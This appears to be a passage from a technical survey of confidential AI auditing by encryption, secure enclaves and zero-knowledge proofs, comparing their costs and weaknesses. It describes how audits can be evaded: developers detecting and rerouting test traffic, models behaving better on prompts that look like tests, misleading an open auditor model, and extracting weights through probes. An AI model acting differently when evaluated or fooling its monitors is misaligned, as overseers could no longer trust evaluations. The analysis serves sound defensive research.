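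*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists running the wrong model or scoring rules as a threat, whether somebody swaps them on purpose or misconfigures the system. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can provide evidence of what ran, and Bicakci suggests limiting encryption to small steps such as adding up scores.

Encrypted prompts could make cheating easier. If ordinary customers send readable text and only auditors send ciphertexts, the developer can tell when it is being tested. It could then send all encrypted traffic to a more cautious model without reading the questions, much as Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test and changed how they ran.

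An auditor can partly guard against this by sending some prompts twice, once encrypted and once through the public interface, and comparing the answers. The developer can't tell which encrypted prompts are duplicates. If the substitute model answers 5% of such prompts differently, 60 duplicates will reveal a difference 95% of the time. But small numerical errors under encryption can also change an answer, so the auditor has to allow for some differences. A substitute that differs only on dangerous requests, where the check matters most, would pass unless the duplicates include such requests, and the auditor would then have to show those requests to the developer.

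### What the answers and the traffic reveal

Encryption protects the weights only until somebody decrypts an answer. An auditor with enough answers can train an imitation of the model, which yp-edu mentions as the first naive way to analyse a system that one can only query. Limiting the number of questions or releasing only a total score makes this harder. Bluemke and colleagues' main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any single input.

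According to Belfort, the developer can also see when each request reaches the server, how large it is and which network address it comes from. A thousand requests in a row from an evaluator's address are easy to recognise as a test.

The model itself may also detect the test. Homomorphic encryption is designed to give the same result as the unencrypted calculation, so a model that would detect an artificial scenario in readable text will also detect it in an encrypted prompt. If it behaves better on prompts that look like tests, encryption won't change that. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* argues that testing inputs and outputs alone can't cover everything a model might do, because its behaviour depends on where and how it is deployed. The paper recommends examining the model's internals.

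### Looking inside the model

The paper distinguishes four degrees of access. With black-box access, evaluators see only inputs and outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some internal values, such as activations, the numbers that pass between layers. With de facto white-box access, they can run any analysis on the model but can't copy the weights. With white-box access, they have full access, including to the weights. Encryption is attractive because it seems to offer de facto white-box access.

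An audit could use a network's internal values in two ways. The developer could return encrypted activations for the auditor to decrypt, but the auditor could then calculate the weights, as the client could in Galanopoulos and colleagues' version of DNAGPT. Otherwise the developer has to run the analysis under encryption and return only its result. The table gives estimates of how many levels this adds to those the network already needs.

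| Analysis | Computation under encryption | Levels added |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, which pushes the model towards some behaviour | Add a list of numbers to the activations | 0 |
| Linear probe, which tests whether activations contain a concept | One weighted sum | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as easily interpreted features | Weighted sums and an accurate ReLU | about 15 |
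| Gradients, which measure how the output responds to each value | A backward pass through the network | nearly as many as the forward pass |

The auditor can encrypt a probe's weights to hide what the probe detects, but then the developer can't check the probe. A probe with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one activation unchanged, and 4,096 of these return every activation for a token. The developer therefore has to limit how many probes the auditor may run.

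Computing gradients takes far more depth. The server starts from the model's error and works back to the first layer, multiplying by each layer's weights and by the slope of each activation. These multiplications follow the ones from the forward pass, so their levels add to those the forward pass used.

ReBoot gives exact level counts for small networks with encrypted weights and quadratic activations. In the forward pass, a hidden layer uses two levels, or three if it needs a mask, for an average of about 2.5. Training also requires the server to update the weights, which takes two more levels. The table counts the levels from these steps.

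| Hidden layers | Forward pass | Gradients through the whole network | Training step through the whole network | Training step in ReBoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 | 18 | 13 |

ReBoot saves levels by giving each hidden layer its own small classifier and its own error, so a gradient never passes through more than one layer. An auditor can't use this shortcut because it is a way of training a new network. The auditor needs the gradients of the model that the developer has already trained, and those pass through every layer.

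An auditor doesn't update the weights, so the third column applies. Sixteen levels fit easily into ring degree 65,536 without refreshing, and the three-layer network would need only 13 if the weights were readable. Leveled encryption can therefore provide gradients for small networks. ReBoot refreshes because training repeats the step many times, and it reserves another 16 levels for refreshing. Its networks need 24, 27 and 29 levels in total, and the two deeper ones use ring degree 131,072.

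Transformers are harder to analyse under encryption. Felid's system, using refreshes, fine-tuned a two-layer language model on a batch of 16 inputs in 650 seconds, or about 41 seconds per input. Its designers had already simplified the task by replacing softmax with a simpler function and training only a small set of added weights. The language models that people use have dozens of layers. In 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called homomorphic encryption "far from being ready to use in modern LLMs". Bel-0 has since weakened that judgement for generating text, but not for this kind of analysis.

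Some methods explain a model's answers without using its internals. yp-edu points to occlusion, which removes part of the input to see whether the answer changes, and to Shapley values, which divide the credit for an answer among the parts of the input. Neither needs more depth than a normal run, but both need many runs. Exact Shapley values for a prompt with 20 parts require testing every combination of parts, or about a million prompts. At five seconds each, this would take Bel-0 two months, so an auditor would have to test only a sample.

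### Audits that need only a few levels

An audit needs little depth if somebody has already run the network and only the comparison remains. Suppose a lender has a list of loan decisions, and a regulator sends the lender an encrypted list showing which applicants belong to a group. If the decisions are (1, 0, 1, 1) and the group list is (1, 1, 0, 1), the lender multiplies them entry by entry to get an encrypted (1, 0, 0, 1), then adds the entries. The regulator decrypts the encrypted result, 2, and learns that two of the three group members got a loan. This takes one level, no matter how complicated the model is.

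*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* presents SealCall, a system that applies the same idea to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by calling tools such as email and file storage. Specialised auditing companies could check each call before it takes effect, but they would see the user's data. In the paper's example, an office agent may read internal prices but may send only the public price list, and only to one named customer. To check an email, the auditor would have to see the internal prices too.

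SealCall divides the work among the agent, an audit service and a trusted controller on the user's side, which holds the secret key. The controller

- collects the user's instructions, the proposed call and the relevant parts of the history;
- turns them into a list of, for example, 256 numbers, using a small language model and features such as the tool's name;
- encrypts the list and sends it to the audit service;
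- decrypts the scores that come back, and blocks the call if the highest is above a threshold.

The audit service holds encrypted examples of unsafe calls in the same format. It scores how similar the encrypted list is to each example by the same multiplying and adding. Ring degree 8,192 is enough for this, with a 200-bit modulus that includes two 40-bit levels. If the call or the relevant circumstances change after the check, the controller requires a new check.

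The paper tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed calls, 535 of them unsafe, from two public collections of agent behaviour. Its mean F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe calls it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.840 out of 1. SealCall blocked 11% of the safe calls. Its encrypted decisions matched the unencrypted ones in all 760 comparisons.

Each encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds in a typical configuration with 16 examples. The same scoring takes about 19 microseconds unencrypted, so encryption made it roughly 9,000 times slower. The controller spent more time than that turning the text into numbers, which took 0.485 seconds. The trusted party does all the language processing, and the encrypted part compares short lists.

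The depth limit did not reduce accuracy here. Logistic regression, a weighted sum of the same input features, reached an F1 of 0.913 and took 0.043 seconds under encryption. A more complex classifier scored 0.905 and took 15 seconds.

A bigger problem is the information missing from the list of numbers. Another of the paper's tests changed only the user's permissions, such as who may receive a message, and kept the proposed call the same. SealCall did not get all four versions right in any of the 80 scenarios. On 416 of the original calls, StepGuard-4B, a language model built to judge such calls, reached an F1 of 0.882, compared with 0.837 for SealCall. Running a model of that kind under encryption would bring back the depth problem.

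SealCall also assumes that the audit service follows the agreed procedure. A dishonest service could return a valid ciphertext with a false score, and the controller would let an unsafe call through.

It is also unclear whom the encryption helps. The controller sees the similarity to every example, so it can submit a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere and read off one number of each example. After 256 such queries, it has every example in full. The paper accepts this because it assumes the controller is trusted, and says that protecting the examples would require a protocol that reveals less. But a service that doesn't mind the controller learning its examples could send them to it. The controller could do the scoring itself in 19 microseconds, and the user's data would never leave the controller.

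## Confidential audits by secure hardware, proofs and joint computation

Homomorphic encryption meets one of the five requirements that Bluemke and colleagues list for a confidential audit, and it is hardest to use on the large models that most need auditing. Many people who work on audits would rather not use it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, finds that researchers seem to agree that trusted execution environments are the more practical way to run a model privately.

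*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts from companies, government and civil society and found that developers' security worries are holding back outside evaluation.

### How an enclave works

The processor encrypts everything that a trusted execution environment, or enclave, keeps in memory, using a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. The company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data. The evaluator and the developer also need to know which program is running inside, and they find out through attestation:

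1. The chip maker burns a unique secret into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The chip signs these hashes, together with a new public key for the enclave and a random number that the evaluator or developer has just chosen. The random number shows that the report is fresh.
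4. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, it encrypts its data for the enclave's key and sends it.

The developer sends the enclave encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends it encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts both in its sealed memory, runs the model, releases the agreed result and shuts down. Because the chip works on decrypted numbers, it can compute ReLU, softmax and division as usual, and multiplicative depth doesn't matter.

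Attestation shows that the agreed program ran, but a program that prints the weights would also get a valid attestation. Both parties therefore have to read the code or limit what leaves the enclave. A limit on output size is the easiest to trust. An evaluator who receives 1,000 pass-or-fail results learns at most 1,000 bits, while 8 billion weights at 16 bits each take 128 billion bits.

### From a small open model to a secret one

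In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built such an audit on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. They rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to four bits to save memory, then tested the model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
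| No enclave, graphics processor, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only 10%, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it required renting a larger machine. Most of the remaining gap, a factor of 48 in cost between the enclave and the graphics processor, came from using ordinary processor cores. Still, these four cores, at 38 cents an hour, ran Llama 3.1 8B slightly faster than Bel-0 runs it under encryption on eight B200 processors. The comparison slightly favors the enclave, since the rounded model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the 16-bit version scored 58.9%.

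The design also lets users check that they are getting the model the auditor tested, which encrypted prompts don't let them do. The enclave publishes the audit result in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. When a user later sends a question to a second enclave, that enclave checks that its model has the same hash and attaches an attestation to the answer. This only works if the developer serves its customers from enclaves.

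OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested the process with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 in place of its secret models, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. The model ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest writing and approving the computation.

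*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test with real secrets, an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an auditing institute, used prompts on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set. The model ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. Google does not publish the model's size, but at two bytes per weight that memory holds at most 40 billion weights.

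Each side may also want to hide its code, which makes it hard for the other side to approve it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send anything out.

Google's software for Gemini uses its own unpublished functions, which would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that part of the code would go uninspected. Google also owned the data centre and ran the service that verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust that service as well as the chips. An enclave protects its users as long as the host and the chip maker don't collude, and here the host was the company from which the evaluators were hiding their questions. This was still better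 than a promise not to keep logs, because Google would have had to subvert its own published system to read the questions.

Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes that the secure audit infrastructure implemented so far falls short of what is possible.

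### Looking inside a sealed model

These evaluations used only the model's answers. A 2026 proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, would let outsiders examine the model's internal computations in a "glass-box" evaluation. The model would run in an enclave, and a standard interface would let the evaluator run analyses without seeing the raw weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information leaves. According to the proposal, the enclaves are ready for production, but the interface is a design that still has to be built and tested.

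Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested part of a similar design. Its evaluation tool copied the activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, inside enclaves on eight Nvidia H200 processors. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclaves made this 33% slower, compared with 7% in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service. Normally the graphics processor replays a recorded sequence of steps for each token. To copy activations, the tool has to turn the recording off, so the main processor sends hundreds of separate instructions across an encrypted link.

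The 33% does not include the time the analysis takes. In one set of reported timings, apparently for another model, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds. A run that copied activations took 1.567 seconds without an enclave, about 3.5 times as long, and 2.168 seconds inside one, about 4.9 times as long.

That is still fast compared with Felid's encrypted training step for a two-layer language model. But an evaluator who receives exact activations from an enclave can solve for the weights, so the controlled exit must release only a limited number of summaries, such as probe scores.

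### An auditor in a box

An enclave can also hold the auditor. An open-source prototype of an "auditor in a box" runs an open language model inside the enclave, where it reads private data from two parties that don't trust each other. Both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the prompts, the code and the permitted output. For example, an evaluator could ask every week whether a developer had trained on its customers' personal data. The model would read the developer's records and release only a yes or no. Under homomorphic encryption, the same check would require running a language model on encrypted records.

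If the model flags something harmless, the developer can appeal by submitting more context. The model judges this context under prompts that both sides have signed, and a public log of appeals reveals repeated attempts to get a better verdict.

Deliberate deception is harder to handle. Because the model is open, a dishonest party can test texts on its own copy until it finds one that misleads the model. The enclave also can't verify that the developer has submitted all its records, so a human evaluator would have to visit periodically to check. The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but it is still a demonstration.

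### Proofs of correct execution

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of the chip maker's signature. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which binds it to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from running the committed weights on the question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

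To build the proof, the developer writes the calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers. Rounding a division is a good example, since it can't be written as a sum or a product. The number b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number exactly when

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c

For 17/5, the left side is 39. With b = 3, the right side is 30 + r, so r is 9, which is allowed. With b = 4, r would have to be −1, and with b = 2 it would have to be 19, so neither is allowed.

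The developer then encodes all the numbers as polynomials, which agree everywhere if the equations hold. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the verifier picks a point at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false proof passes with a probability of at most about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴, so the verifier needs to check only a few values. The developer's work grows with the total number of operations, regardless of how many run in sequence.

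*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, which uses zero-knowledge proofs for audits. A developer makes cryptographic commitments to its weights and dataset, proves that it trained those weights on that dataset, then proves the result of any test that an auditor requests. This keeps the weights secret but reveals the architecture. Checking whether a film recommender was suppressing an item cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. Comparing a rights-holder's work with about a thousand training images cost $108. For MobileNet, a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

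The models have since become far larger. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents. The thousand-prompt test that would take Bel-0 about three days would need at most 26 hours of proving and $64. However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models.

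FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic proved the security of its protocol in the proof-checking language Lean. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply.

Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models of up to 13 billion weights, but its proving time of 130.6 seconds is for a single 512-token challenge, and a real training run processes trillions of tokens.

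Proofs of this kind also require exact arithmetic, so Sable replaces the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most likely next token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. An auditor would therefore test a slightly different model unless the developer served the whole-number version to everyone.

Some checks avoid this overhead by revealing part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier proof system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. The paper's method commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a random path through the network. But the client receives the weights along that path, which a developer with a secret model can't allow.

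The main limitation of a confidential audit is that the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. If the developer must commit to its weights first, it can't train on the questions before the test, but it could train its next model on them.

### Joint computation

Secure multi-party computation hides both sides' data without special hardware. It splits every private number between the parties, including the weights, as hybrid protocols do with the values at each activation. To add two numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplying two split numbers or computing a ReLU requires the parties to exchange messages. At the end, they combine only their shares of the result. Versions that assume everyone follows the protocol are poorly suited to audits, and versions that withstand cheating need much more communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an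 eight-layer image classifier this way could take 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in network fees. Running a trained model takes far less traffic.

### The methods side by side

The table covers the case where a developer and an evaluator each have something to keep secret. In the homomorphic row, the evaluator encrypts its prompts and the developer runs the model.

| Method | What stays hidden | What the parties must trust | Is correct execution proved? | Does depth matter? | Large model shown |
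|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Questions from the developer, weights from the evaluator | The difficulty of lattice problems | No | Yes, it sets the parameters or the number of refreshes | Llama 3.1 8B (Bel-0) |
| Enclave | Questions from the developer, weights from the evaluator, both from the host | The chip maker and the approved code | Yes, by the chip's signature | No | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights |
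| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights from the evaluator, but no questions from the developer | The difficulty of breaking the proof system | Yes, mathematically | No, only the total number of operations | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights |
| Multi-party computation | Each party's data from the other | That parties follow the protocol, in the cheaper versions | Only in the costlier versions | Partly, since more layers need more exchanges | ImageNet classifiers, combined with homomorphic encryption |

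### Trust in the chip maker

The argument for homomorphic encryption, despite this table, is that the operator never gets readable data, so nobody has to trust a chip. Enclaves require trust in their makers, and researchers have repeatedly found physical and side-channel weaknesses in enclaves. The makers also generate the secret keys and vouch for them, so anyone who controlled that process could sign a false report for any software. According to Gloria Z, the biggest problem is that outsiders can't inspect how a chip was designed and made.

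This matters less when a research institute tests a company's chatbot, because the institute can reasonably assume that Intel or Nvidia won't risk its business to help the company cheat. In a treaty between states, however, the audited side would own the machines and might have influence over the chip makers in its country. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers. Faking the result would then require compromising all of them, but breaking any one would be enough to steal the weights or the questions.

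The parties can also choose who bears the risk. If the developer hosts the enclave, the weights never leave its building, and a weakness in the chip would mainly expose the evaluator's questions. Writing new questions takes less work than training a new model.

Mathematical assumptions can change too, as Anthropic's lattice algorithm showed, and an evaluator who rejects enclaves still needs another way to check which model answered. But Gloria Z points out that an attestation covers only one enclave, not the whole machine, so the owner could start a second enclave next to it with a different model.

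### Combining the methods

Bicakci suggests encrypting only small steps, such as adding up scores, and this can be done inside an enclave. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. The evaluator wants to hide which answers it counts as dangerous, even if someone breaks the enclave. It encrypts a list of 4,000 entries, with a 1 for every dangerous option and a 0 for the others. The enclave runs the model on the readable questions, makes a matching list of the options the model chose, and combines the two lists as the lender did with its loan decisions. The evaluator then decrypts the number of dangerous answers.

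The encrypted list fits into one ciphertext at ring degree 8,192, the size SealCall uses. An exact scheme such as BGV would make the total safe to share. A broken enclave would still expose the questions and weights, so the extra protection is worthwhile only if the grading is more sensitive than the questions.

Encryption can also make checking easier. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that methods for hiding data can also be used to verify the computation with little overhead. The duplicate prompts in an encrypted audit are a simple example.

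Adding a zero-knowledge proof to homomorphic encryption would provide secrecy and certainty without trusted hardware, but their slowdowns would multiply. If the proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the encrypted calculation, as Solberg's does for an unencrypted one, Bel-0 would need 25 to 30 seconds per token instead of 0.6. It would probably take even longer, because Sable's equations are designed for a model's ordinary arithmetic, not for operations on ciphertexts with moduli of more than a thousand bits.
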